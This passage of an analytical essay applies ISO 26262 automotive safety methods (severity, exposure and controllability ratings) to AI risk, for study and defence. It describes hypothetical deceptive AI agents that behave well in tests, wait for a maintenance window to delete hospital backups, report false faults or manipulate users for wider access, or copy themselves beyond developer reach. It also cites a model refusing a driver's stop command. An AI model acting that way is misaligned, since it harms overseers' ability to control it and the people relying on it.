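*The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) proposes defining the intended function of fully automated driving so that it cannot be unsafe. An emergency brake is specified to brake for an obstacle, which can be dangerous when there is a pedestrian in front and a heavy truck close behind. Developers of an automated driving system need not specify any particular reaction. They can specify that it will "drive safely from A to B", which is safe by definition. A crash caused by a software bug and one caused by a weak sensor are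 then both deviations from the specification, so a single hazard analysis can cover what ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 now divide between them.

To specify what "safely" means in the definition, Warg and colleagues use a *risk norm*, which sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, from frightening a pedestrian to killing one. Developers then divide all possible incidents into types and estimate how much each type contributes to each class. In an invented example, 70% of collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users at under 10 km/h cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. The total for each class must stay below its maximum. Collisions count toward the same limits whether a fault or an insufficiency caused them.

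The paper leaves the maximum frequencies open because society has not settled how safe is safe enough. It also notes that totals can hide an injustice. If children were harder to detect, a system could stay within its limit on deaths even though everyone it killed was a child, and according to the paper, probably no one would accept that.

"Do what the user intends" seems to do the same for AI, by treating flattery, wrongly learned goals and deception as deviations from one specification. But Warg's proposal relies on developers being able to translate "safely" into frequencies, which they can do because car crashes have a limited number of types and decades of injury statistics. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways an AI system can fail to do what a user intends. Intentions are also hard to infer from behaviour. The people who tried the new GPT-4o liked it, but OpenAI said in its first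 statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The phrase also leaves out everyone except the user. Warg and colleagues point out that an automated car's promise extends to other road users, and "safely" includes them. A user may also intend to hurt someone. If an AI system helped an attacker shut down a power grid, it would be doing what its user intended, so by that definition nothing would have gone wrong. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think alignment need not do so in principle.

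Developers therefore train models to refuse some requests, and this can also go wrong. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, tested four language models in an open-source system that turns a driver's spoken commands into vehicle controls. One model refused a command to stop. They ran 30 commands to show that such failures exist, not to estimate how common they are. ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's guidance on AI, defines value alignment as agreement with both human values and the expected human intent, but it needs a rule for when the two conflict.

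### The case for a third category

ISO gave functional insufficiencies their own standard because they needed different measures, and the same reasoning suggests a separate category for misalignment. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind also sort AI risks by the measures they need. They distinguish mistakes, where a system doesn't know that its output will cause harm, from misalignment, where it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well against AI mistakes as against human ones. For misalignment, they treat the AI as a possible adversary and borrow monitoring and access limits from computer security, as a company might guard against an untrusted employee. They also warn against training a model on its monitor's verdicts, because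 it may learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

The boundary between faults and flawed intentions is not sharp. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly, to include instinct-like biases the model has learned and harmful actions that training has taught it to consider good. By that standard, GPT-4o's flattery might count as misalignment, even though nobody suspects the model of plotting. They also say that their categories overlap and that many real cases will combine them.

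Others see less need for the distinction. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, treat misalignment as one kind of malfunction beside "pure malfunctions", and argue that either could lead to loss of control. Many of their precautions, such as giving a system only the permissions its task requires, limit the damage from both. Experience with cars is also a reason not to add frameworks. Werling and colleagues found that the existing standards overlap, which duplicates work, and can leave gaps in responsibility. Treating faults and insufficiencies separately works while a driver is there to correct a gentle drift out of the lane, but BMW's team combined them in one framework for a car whose driver may look away.

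The reply is convincing for rating hazards. A hospital that loses its patient files suffers the same harm whether the cause was a memory error, a bad objective or a deceptive model, so one severity rating covers all three. The reply is much weaker for the evidence. A shared budget like Warg's works only if developers can estimate how often each cause will produce harm, and a deceptive model can make that estimate unreliable by behaving well in tests. For deceptive models, developers would need to show that the monitoring and access limits would keep the files safe even if the model were trying to delete them.

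## Severity: a scale that ends at one death

The top class of the automotive severity scale, S3, covers a crash that may kill one person. Researchers worry about some AI harms that would kill thousands or more, and others that would kill nobody but could never be undone. The scale does not have separate classes for these outcomes.

### How an injury becomes a class

ISO (2018) bases its severity classes on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine publishes. AIS 0 means no injury. AIS 1 covers light injuries such as whiplash, AIS 2 covers moderate injuries such as a simple fracture of a long bone, and AIS 3 covers severe injuries that are not life-threatening, such as a skull fracture without brain injury. AIS 4 injuries are life-threatening, but the patient will probably survive. With AIS 5 injuries survival is uncertain, and AIS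 6 injuries are extremely critical or fatal.

The same type of accident can injure people lightly or badly, so an annex to the standard converts AIS grades into severity classes by probability:

| Class | Chance of injury | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Under 10% for AIS 1 to 6 | Damage while parking |
| S1 | Over 10% for AIS 1 to 6 | Collision with another car at very low speed |
| S2 | Over 10% for AIS 3 to 6 | Car hits a pedestrian or cyclist at low speed |
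| S3 | Over 10% for AIS 5 to 6 | Front collision that deforms the passenger compartment |

An event gets the highest class whose condition it meets. A type of collision in which 30% of people suffer an injury of AIS 3 or worse, and 8% suffer one of AIS 5 or worse, is S2. If the 8% rises to 12%, the collision becomes S3, the same class as a crash that is certain to kill.

Engineers can estimate these probabilities from the physics of a crash. For *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the driverless-car company Waymo rated 18 actual and 29 simulated collisions and minor contacts, using the change in each vehicle's velocity and the direction of the force. None reached S2 or S3. To add detail, Waymo split S1 by whether an airbag would deploy.

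### One death and fifty deaths

ISO's risk assessment focuses on the harm to each person at risk, in the car or near it. Engineers may rate a combination of injuries higher than the worst single injury, but they cannot go above S3. A malfunction that kills one driver therefore gets the same severity rating as one that kills fifty people.

This matters more for buses, which the standard has covered since 2018. Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020), in *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*, rated driver-assistance systems on a 40-foot city bus. They took into account that passengers may be standing without seat belts and that a bus can harm a pedestrian more than a car can. But S3 left them no way to record how many people were on board. The highest level they assigned was C, and their levels were broadly comparable to those for cars, partly because they expected trained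 bus drivers to cope better with a malfunction.

The ceiling caused little trouble in car engineering because a car carries few people. Even a crash that kills everyone in two full cars is only about ten times as deadly as one that kills a single driver. Crashes caused by the same defect also tend to happen one at a time, so the first few can alert the manufacturer, which recalls the rest of the cars. A recall would come too late if a software update made every car swerve at the same moment. ISO tells engineers to ignore how many vehicles have a system when they rate exposure, so a defect gets the same level in a thousand cars as in a million.

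### Scales that count deaths

IEC 61508, the generic standard that ISO 26262 adapts, separates one death from many. Part 5 includes an example chart, called a risk graph, with four classes of consequence: minor injury, serious permanent injury or one death, several deaths, and very many deaths. The automotive scale has no counterpart to the last two. For the worst combination, which involves very many deaths, the chart replaces the integrity level with a note that a single electronic safety system is not sufficient.

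*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists aviation's five severity categories as No Effect, Minor, Major, Hazardous and Catastrophic. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the US limit for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing as one per billion flight-hours. This scale also has a ceiling, but it is the loss of an airliner rather than one death. An airliner with 400 passengers faces the same limit as one with 100.

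Regulators of hazardous industrial sites often use an F-N curve, which has no top severity class. It plots F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, against N on logarithmic axes. The regulator draws a limit line, and a site's curve should stay below it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set one reference point in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years.

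The slope of the limit line is a value judgement. If ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare, every death counts equally. The traditional Dutch guideline for industrial sites is steeper. It allows an accident with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years and one with 100 or more deaths once in 10 million years, so ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times as rare.

### Scales written for AI

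Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose six Harm Severity Levels (HSL) for AI. The lowest starts at one death, roughly where the automotive scale stops:

| Level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSL-1 | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| HSL-2 | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| HSL-3 | 700 | $7 billion | The 9/11 attacks |
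| HSL-4 | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| HSL-5 | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| HSL-6 | 500 million | $400 trillion | A Third World War |

Wisakanto and colleagues set the death thresholds by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers and rounding the results: 21, then 21 × 34, then 21 × 34 × 55. They made each level wider than the one below it because harm from AI can cascade through society. They then converted the deaths into other kinds of harm, mostly at $10 million per death. At that rate HSL-4 should start at $400 billion, so the listed $40 billion is probably a misprint. The unemployment threshold for HSL-5 is probably also a misprint, because it is 15,000 people while the threshold for HSL-4 is 12 million.

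Assessors also estimate how likely the harm is, and a table turns the two estimates into a risk level from 0 to 9. An HSL-1 harm with a chance above one in ten gets a 4. An HSL-6 harm gets a 6 even if its chance is between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. The higher rating makes sense in terms of expected deaths, because 500 million deaths at those odds amount to 5 to 50, while a near-certain accident that kills one person amounts to at most one. When the paper came out, the tool was a spreadsheet undergoing its first user tests, and the paper has no data on whether assessors agree on the levels.

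Legislators and AI companies have mostly set a single threshold instead of a scale. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. OpenAI set a higher threshold in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

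An incident that killed 500 people could be catastrophic under California's SB 53 and still fall short of OpenAI's definition. The law's thresholds imply a value of about $20 million per casualty and OpenAI's imply something like $100 million, while Wisakanto and colleagues use $10 million. ISO 26262 requires no such figure because its severity scale includes only injuries.

One automotive rule carries over to AI misuse rather well. If an airbag fails to inflate in a crash that something else caused, ISO lets engineers count only the difference between the injuries with and without a working airbag. Similarly, if a terrorist could have carried out an attack without AI, only the harm the model added should be attributed to it. Koessler and colleagues give an example of a risk threshold that works this way, limiting how far an AI system may increase the likelihood of a given amount of damage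 from cybercrime.

### Nine steps above ASIL D

The simplest way to fit such harms into the automotive method is to extend its severity scale. A step in the ASIL table stands for roughly a factor of ten, so each tenfold rise in deaths would add one class. If S3 stands for one death, S4 is ten deaths, S5 is a hundred, and S12 is a billion.

For a billion deaths, the class numbers add up to 19 with the worst exposure and controllability ratings, E4 and C3. That is nine steps above the 10 that ASIL D requires. Even with the mildest ratings that count, E1 and C1, the sum is 14, so no combination in the table would bring the hazard down to D.

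Each step also means that dangerous failures must be ten times as rare. ISO's target for random hardware failures at ASIL D is less than one per 100 million hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. Nine steps above ASIL D, the target would be 10⁻¹⁷ per hour, or one failure in about 11 trillion years, some 800 times the age of the universe. This target would be 100 million times stricter than the aviation limit.

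The figure applies to a single copy of the system, which makes it less absurd than it sounds. A million copies running without a break would have about a one in 11 million chance of causing the catastrophe in a given year. With a billion deaths at stake, that is 88 expected deaths a year. A million machines that just met the ASIL D target, and killed one person at each failure, would also cause 88 deaths a year. The totals match because the extended scale gives every death the same weight. A regulator who preferred the Dutch slope would make the target a hundred times stricter for each tenfold rise in deaths, and so require 10⁻²⁶ per hour.

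Nobody could demonstrate either rate. By the formula in ISO 21448's annex, showing a rate of 10⁻¹⁷ per hour with 95% confidence takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ hours without a failure. A million copies running continuously would need 34 million years, and they would not be independent tests, because they run the same model and share its flaws. Analysis can't replace the testing, because the analysis may be wrong. If even one safety argument in a million contains a serious mistake, an argument for 10⁻¹⁷ can't justify a figure much below one in a million. The hardware target also does not cover design mistakes or misaligned aims.

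Wisakanto and colleagues reserve their lowest likelihood level for probabilities below one in a trillion, and give perpetual motion machines and provable impossibilities as examples. A single copy's yearly chance of failure, one in 11 trillion, would belong in that level. Under the extended scale, the developer would therefore effectively have to prove that the harm cannot happen. For a billion-death hazard, it would be more practical to remove the system's means of causing the harm, for instance by keeping it away from the equipment it would need.

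### Harm that cannot be undone

Counting deaths also ignores whether anyone can recover from a harm. Machinery engineers make this distinction for single injuries. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026), a study of injuries from contact with robots, uses classes based on the machinery safety standard EN ISO 12100. A broken bone is S2 because it heals with medical care, an amputated limb is S3 because it is irreversible, and a fatal injury is S4. The automotive classes instead depend on the threat to life, so a permanent injury that is not life-threatening can rate below a life-threatening one that heals completely.

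For an industry, recovery means being able to stop the harm and learn from it. Carmakers can recall a model after the first crashes, and the examples in ISO's severity annex come from analyses of past accidents. AI developers can sometimes do the same, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update.

Some AI harms would remove that option. A developer can't recall an agent that has copied itself to computers beyond the developer's reach, or a model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) the developer has published. There may be no injuries at that point, so a rating based on injuries so far would be S0. But every later mistake by that system will be harder to correct.

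The extended scale treats extinction as an ordinary increment at its far end. Killing all eight billion people is less than one step above killing one billion, even though humanity could recover only from the latter. HSL-6 similarly groups an economic collapse from which societies might recover with an AI system that "robustly" disempowers humanity.

Adding a few severity steps for irreversible harm would only partly solve this, because irreversibility affects what evidence a developer can use as well as how bad the harm is. A carmaker may release a system with some uncertainty and watch how it performs on the road. If the first failure could cause permanent harm, the developer needs the evidence before release. This is a reason to rate reversibility separately, with a worst value that would rule out any safety argument that relies on fixing problems later.

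### Harm without injury

ISO 26262 defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health. Koopman and Widen point out that this leaves out property loss. Engineers may rate an event S0 if it clearly causes only material damage, and an S0 event gets no ASIL. By that rule, an AI agent that irrecoverably erased $10 billion of a bank's assets would need no safety measures. The rule is reasonable for dented bumpers, which insurance covers, but it makes little sense for AI systems that handle money and records.

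A severity scale can include economic loss because it is measured in dollars. Other harms are harder to quantify. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, describes damage to fundamental rights and to the information environment as inherently qualitative. According to the memo, the severity of loss of control is also hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much.

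Concentration of power is particularly hard to rate. A small group that used AI to take lasting control of a government might not kill anyone or destroy any property, in which case it would cross neither the 50-casualty nor the $1 billion threshold in SB 53. Wisakanto and colleagues include harms close to this one, with unprecedented social control and oppression among their examples for HSL-5 and near-total capture of economic value by AI among those for HSL-6. But they used judgement to put these at the same levels as at least 3.5 million and at least 500 million deaths, respectively, and gave no conversion rate that another assessor could check.

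Where severity can't be measured, Caputo and colleagues suggest describing scenarios instead. The full scenario defines the top tier, and partial versions define the lower ones. For concentration of power, the top tier might be a government that no court, election or army can remove, and a lower tier might be an agency that uses AI to evade its legal oversight. These tiers can be ranked, but the distances between them are unknown, so adding them to exposure and controllability ratings, as the ASIL table requires, would give a number without a clear meaning.

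### Whether to keep the ceiling

A capped scale is easier to use. The experts in Khastgir's workshop disagreed about severity even with only four classes to choose from, and those classes are based on decades of crash data. Nobody has comparable data for an AI disaster that kills a million people, so experts' ratings would probably differ more. Khastgir and colleagues also note that experts disagree about which events count as "black swans", extreme and surprising events that can't be predicted from accident records.

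A ceiling also limits the cost of caution. A note in ISO's standard advises engineers to choose the higher class whenever there is reasonable doubt, which on the automotive scale can raise a severity rating by three classes at most. Without a ceiling, an analyst who could not rule out a billion deaths would have to add nine steps, and a remote, merely imagined scenario could take up the whole safety budget. The extra steps would also accomplish little by themselves, because ISO 26262 has no methods more demanding than those for ASIL D.

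The scale doesn't distinguish harms beyond a single death, and almost all the harms that make frontier AI a special concern are worse than that. A warehouse robot that might crush one worker and a model that might help someone start a pandemic would both be rated S3. If their exposure and controllability ratings were also equal, they would get the same integrity level, and a developer could claim to have treated both with equal rigor. The argument for a cap supports having few classes, but it doesn't support putting the last one at a single death.

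A workable compromise, based on the IEC's risk graph, would be for an AI scale to keep S1 to S3 and add one class for mass deaths and another for unrecoverable harm, without specifying how many factors of ten separate them. As on the IEC's chart, no single safeguard would be enough for the top class, however carefully engineers built it. The developer would have to add independent protection or change the system so that it could not cause the harm, rather than achieve a tenfold lower failure rate.

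## Exposure: how often the dangerous situation arises

Carmakers can rate exposure by using traffic statistics to estimate how much time cars spend in a situation such as busy motorway traffic, because drivers decide where cars go. But an automated car makes some of those decisions itself, and people use general-purpose AI models in ways nobody has listed.

### Share of time or number of occasions

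ISO lets engineers measure exposure by how long a situation lasts or by how often it occurs:

| Class | Share of operating time | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Not specified | Less than once a year for the great majority of drivers |
| E2 | Under 1% | A few times a year for the great majority of drivers |
| E3 | 1% to 10% | Once a month or more for an average driver |
| E4 | Over 10% | Almost every drive, on average |

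E0 is for events such as an aeroplane landing on the motorway, and engineers must record why they excluded such events. ISO also allows engineers to argue for QM when a fatal, uncontrollable event requires several unlikely circumstances at once. One of its examples is a crashed car lying partly in water with its high-voltage system exposed.

Frequency and duration can give different exposure classes. Drivers reverse on almost every trip, but only briefly, so reversing is E4 by frequency and E2 by duration. A reversing event rated S3 and C3 would therefore be ASIL D if exposure is rated by frequency, but ASIL B if it is rated by duration.

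The right measure depends on whether the fault or the situation comes first. A fault that makes the car surge at a random moment endangers someone behind it only if the car is reversing at that moment, so the share of time spent reversing matters. If the sensor that detects people behind the car has already failed, the danger arises the next time the driver reverses, so the number of occasions matters. ISO recommends frequency for cases like this, in which an existing fault causes a hazardous event soon after the situation begins.

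Some faults stay hidden for years, and a driver may not discover that an airbag doesn't work until a crash. For such devices, ISO estimates exposure as σ × T, where σ is the rate at which the situation occurs and T is the time the fault goes unnoticed. This approximation works only when σ × T is small. If a driver has a serious crash once in 200 years of driving and the fault stays hidden for ten years, the probability of a serious crash during that time is about 5%. A self-test in the airbag system would shorten T, but engineers can't count it at this stage because ISO requires them to rate a system without its own safety mechanisms.

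Engineers mostly choose exposure classes by discussion and judgement. In *Classification of the probability of exposure to hazardous scenarios according to ISO26262* (2023), Oliveira, Santos and colleagues at Ford in Brazil compared two such judgements with data from connected cars. Engineers had chosen E2 for driving an electrified car with its battery at 2% or less, but four months of data from 17,870 vehicles pointed to E1. Some engineers had also chosen E2 for driving at 52 mph or more with tyre pressure at or below 75% of the recommended value. The 678 vehicles in that sample averaged 2.81 such trips a year, which was consistent with E2.

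ISO specifies no limit for E1, so the battery result depends on the Ford team's choice of 0.1% of driving time. The tyre average could also hide a few owners who drive on soft tyres every week.

### A boundary around the situations

Before rating situations, engineers have to list them. Becker and colleagues used 201 for a conventional brake system, but an automated car has to deal with every situation a driver would. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation.

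The operational design domain (ODD), the conditions a system is designed for, narrows the task. According to a draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2024), these conditions can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes a common format, readable by both people and software, that sorts the conditions into scenery (such as road types), environment (such as weather and light) and dynamic objects (such as vehicles and pedestrians).

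Suppose a system drives only on motorways, in dry weather and daylight. Its analysts can leave out icy roads and school crossings, but they still have to include a pedestrian who walks onto the motorway and rain that starts while the car is driving itself. Restricting where the system operates can also raise some exposure ratings. Motorway driving might take up 20% of a car's operating time, but all of the time that this system is driving.

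The European aviation regulator has adapted the ODD for machine-learning components, but *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes the concept as poorly defined. Some engineers use the term for the conditions they ideally expect, and others for the conditions they can specify. A system's ODD may also differ from that of its machine-learning component. For example, "dry weather and daylight" includes a low sun shining into the camera, even if none of the training images showed this.

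### When the car chooses its situations

Warg and colleagues argue that the situations an automated car encounters depend on its own earlier decisions, so engineers can't treat exposure as a fixed input. For a car with a human driver, engineers can estimate exposure from statistics on how people drive, because the component they are analyzing, such as a brake controller, doesn't affect those habits.

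One example is a fault that limits a car's braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt. If full braking is normally 8 m/s², a car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 48 metres to stop, not counting reaction time. With the fault, it needs about 96 metres. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian expects the shorter distance. Exposure therefore depends on how often drivers need to brake much harder than 4 m/s².

An automated car that detects that its brakes are weak can slow to about 70 km/h, at which speed it can again stop within 48 metres. How often it needs hard braking also depends on how it drives. Warg and colleagues imagine developers setting the system to treat braking harder than 3 m/s² as uncomfortable. The car would then leave more room and brake earlier. This comfort setting would reduce exposure to a safety hazard, because the car would very rarely need to brake much harder than 4 m/s².

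The reasoning can then become circular, because the rating depends on the safe behaviour it is supposed to secure. Suppose engineers expect hard braking to be rare and lower the exposure rating from E4 to E2. This reduces the requirement from ASIL D to B, so they develop the system less rigorously. But hard braking is rare only while the software keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. A bug that makes the car follow too closely would make hard braking common, and less rigorous development makes such a bug more likely to remain.

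ISO's rule about safety mechanisms suggests a partial remedy. Engineers could treat cautious driving as one of the system's safety mechanisms, ignore it when rating exposure, and use figures from human drivers instead. This would remove the circularity, but it would give developers no credit for a design that avoids danger, which Warg and colleagues consider an important part of an automated car's safety strategy. Their risk norm avoids the problem because it has no exposure rating.

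They also object to using one frequency for all times and places. Snow depends on the season, and pedestrians run into the road more often in some places than in others. An automated car could use current local data instead of an average that its designers fixed years earlier.

### Uses that nobody has listed

Exposure depends on use even for conventional vehicles. In ISO's examples, reversing takes up less than 1% of a long-haul lorry's operating time but 1% to 10% of a delivery lorry's. ISO can rate the two separately because lorries and buses come in a few recognisable types. A frontier model, however, may draft a wedding speech for one user while checking a drug dose for another, and its developer can't know in advance how common each use will be.

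Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that nobody can feasibly assess the risks of a general-purpose model without a defined operating envelope, because the model has too many applications. She compares this to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle for every purpose.

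Her solution is an ODD for AI, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use. It has five categories:

- the application, such as health or law
- the people involved, including users, those whose data the system uses, and human reviewers
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system or its surroundings through which harm could arise, such as training data or a sensor
- protected characteristics, such as race or disability
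- the organisation's assets, such as data and money

Assessors go through combinations of application, vector and protected characteristic and record the hazards. In one of Khlaaf's examples, these are health, training data and race. The hazard is that a skin-cancer classifier trained on too few images of darker skin may miss cancers in patients who have it.

The method is good for finding hazards that a general test of the model would miss. It is less useful for rating exposure, because Khlaaf leaves the likelihood of a hazard outside the paper's scope. The list also grows quickly, since her 17 sample applications and 19 protected characteristics already make 323 pairs before the other three categories are added.

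Her categories also differ from a car's ODD. A car can detect whether it is on a motorway and disable self-driving elsewhere. "Law" is a subject heading, and a model may not be able to distinguish a curious student's question about a tenancy from one asked by someone facing eviction tomorrow.

The EU's AI Act has a related concept, the "intended purpose", which is the use a provider intends for a system, including the context and conditions, as set out in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The intended purpose largely determines whether the Act treats a system as high-risk. Stettinger, in *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems*, applies the ODD to showing that such systems meet the Act's requirements. General-purpose models don't fit the concept of intended purpose well, so the Act has separate rules for them. A company that puts a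 general-purpose system to a high-risk use can take on the provider's obligations for that use.

ISO 26262 requires engineers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that methods for anticipating misuse of frontier AI are immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

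### Bounding the deployment instead of the model

Developers may not need to list everything a model could do. A company that installs a model in a hospital can decide which records the model may open and which actions it may take. Stix and colleagues recommend controlling the deployment context (the use and the environment), the affordances (the resources through which the system can affect the world) and the permissions (what the system may do with those resources). They focus on these because researchers still understand too little about how a model's abilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control.

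*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a 2025 German specification that defines ODDs for AI on railways, and proposes defining them for all AI applications. This would allow software to detect when a system has left the conditions for which its developers evaluated it.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) contains the most specific proposal for an operational design domain (ODD) for language-model agents. The ODD covers the physical surroundings, what the sensors can perceive, context such as the time of day, authorisation rules, and social norms such as privacy. Within the ODD, a second set of limits specifies the agent's level of autonomy, its permitted actions and tools, and how long it may continue before a checkpoint.

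The paper's example is a care robot that has to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that visit. The corridor to room 12 is poorly lit but still within the operational design domain (ODD), so the robot may use it if it stays below a set speed. This position paper sketches an architecture and lists changing conditions after deployment as one of the unsolved problems.

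Exposure is easy to estimate for a robot with only three rooms to visit. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes domain-specific agents from general-purpose ones, and classes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as general-purpose because it can edit files, run commands and use the internet. Exposure is harder to estimate for such an agent because a boundary that allows all three activities excludes very few situations.

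The reply is convincing for narrower deployments if something other than the model enforces the limits. ISO lets engineers consider external measures that are available and sufficiently independent of the system they are rating. A database that rejects every deletion request from the agent could meet that condition, but an instruction not to delete records could not, because it works only if the agent follows it.

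### A billion conversations a day

ISO requires engineers to ignore fleet size when they rate exposure. A note to the rule explains that they must assume every vehicle has the system, so they can't claim that exposure is low because only some cars have it. The buyer of a rare model therefore gets the same protection as the buyer of a popular one, but the exposure rating also doesn't increase as the fleet grows.

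Suppose that in one of every ten million conversations with an AI model, someone with laboratory skills asks for help in making a dangerous pathogen. If people have a billion conversations with the model each day, this happens 100 times a day, or 36,500 times a year. If all users were equally likely to ask, one who has ten conversations a day would do so about once in 2,700 years. Exposure is therefore E1 when ISO's frequency scale is applied to each user, which results in only ASIL A even with the worst severity and controllability ratings.

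Each of the 100 daily conversations is an opportunity for harm, whether or not harm results. If the model gave dangerous help in 1% of them and other safeguards stopped half of those cases, one case would get through every two days on average.

The same arithmetic applies to cars, where a situation that arises once in ten million drives arises 100 times in a billion. But a brake failure mainly endangers people in or near that car, so a rating per car roughly matches the risk to each of them. A pathogen endangers people who took no part in the conversation, whichever of the billion conversations produced it. Measured across all conversations, the situation arises every day, which would justify E4. With the same severity and controllability ratings, the level would rise from A to D.

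For harm to the user, a rating per person makes more sense, but an average can be misleading. Conversations about suicide may be rare among all users yet happen every night for someone in a crisis. ISO calls for a representative sample of situations. An AI developer would also need to rate vulnerable users separately, because an average that includes the many users who never have such conversations would understate the risk to those who do.

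The exposure rate also depends on the unit. If an agent takes 1,000 actions per task, a situation that arises once in ten million actions arises once in 10,000 tasks. A developer who reported only the rate per action would make the same hazard look a thousand times rarer.

A sensible rule for AI would keep ISO's ban on lowering the exposure rating just because few copies are in use. It would also require counting how often the situation arises across the whole deployment when the harm can reach people outside the conversation.

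### An agent that waits for its chance

These calculations assume that the dangerous behaviour and the situation coincide by chance. Suppose a hospital's backup server is open to changes for five minutes during monthly maintenance. A software fault that occurs at a random moment has about a 1 in 8,600 chance of falling in those five minutes, so the situation is at most E2 by duration.

An agent that wanted to delete the backups could behave normally for the rest of the month and act during the maintenance, so the fact that it lasts only five minutes would give no protection. ISO's frequency measure handles this better because it treats the harmful aim like a fault that is already present. A situation that arises once a month is rated E3. Over a year, σ × T is 12, which is the number of chances the agent would get, not a probability. Testing might not reveal the aim if the agent recognised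 the tests.

An agent with harmful aims could also make dangerous situations more common through its own decisions, just as Warg's car makes them rarer. It could report a false fault so that an administrator opens the server, or convince a user that it needs wider access. Stix and colleagues warn that future, highly advanced systems may manipulate insufficiently informed users into granting them more affordances and permissions. The rate σ would then depend partly on the agent. Records showing that the server had opened only once a month would be weak evidence of this rate, because they came from a time when no agent was trying to get it opened.

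Measured frequencies remain useful for ordinary mistakes. An agent that mistakes two real appointments for a double booking will do so whenever such a case comes up, but it won't look for one. If an agent might seek to cause harm, however, ISO's advice to choose the higher class when in doubt would mean assigning E4 to any situation the agent could wait for or bring about. Every S3 event would then get at least ASIL B, unless it were controllable in general (C0), and exposure would no longer distinguish rare opportunities from common ones. To justify a lower exposure class, the hospital would have to remove the opportunity, for example by keeping a copy of the backups offline and never reconnecting it at the agent's request.

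## Controllability in cars, with and without a driver

When a malfunction happens in a dangerous situation, someone may still prevent the injury. The controllability rating is an estimate of how many people would succeed: at least 99% for C1, at least 90% for C2 and fewer than 90% for C3.

The controllability rating covers only what people can do. The 2011 edition of ISO 26262, which Khastgir and colleagues quote, refers to "the driver or other persons potentially at risk", so the rating can include a pedestrian jumping aside or a lorry driver braking. It excludes a monitoring chip that would switch off a faulty steering motor, because engineers have to rate a system without its own safety mechanisms. They can use the chip later to meet the resulting safety level, but counting it in the rating would lower the standard to which they had to build it.

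### Twenty drivers and no failures

Technical limits and liability concerns delayed the first driver assistance systems, which steer, brake or accelerate for the driver. EUCAR, the European carmakers' research association, reports in its *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022) that three research projects called RESPONSE worked on these problems from 1998 to 2008 and produced a code of practice. Galaske, Farid and Bengler describe the code's test for C2 in *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability*. Twenty ordinary drivers each experience the malfunction in a simulator or a real car, and the system passes only if none of them fails by objective criteria that the organisers set.

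If a share p of all drivers can control the event, the chance that n randomly chosen drivers all succeed is pⁿ. For p = 0.85 and n = 20, that is 3.9%. Twenty successes would therefore be surprising if only 85% of drivers could cope, and the organisers can conclude with 95% confidence that the true share is higher. The number of drivers needed to support a given share at that confidence is

n = log(0.05) / log(p)

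This gives 29 drivers for 90% and 299 for 99%. A single failure would raise the 299 to 473.

The usual test for C2 thus falls slightly short of the C2 threshold. An event that only 88% of drivers can control belongs in C3, but it would pass the test about 8% of the time. The test is much more likely to reject an event that belongs in C2. If 95% of drivers can control the event, which is comfortably within C2, all twenty drivers will succeed in only 36% of tests.

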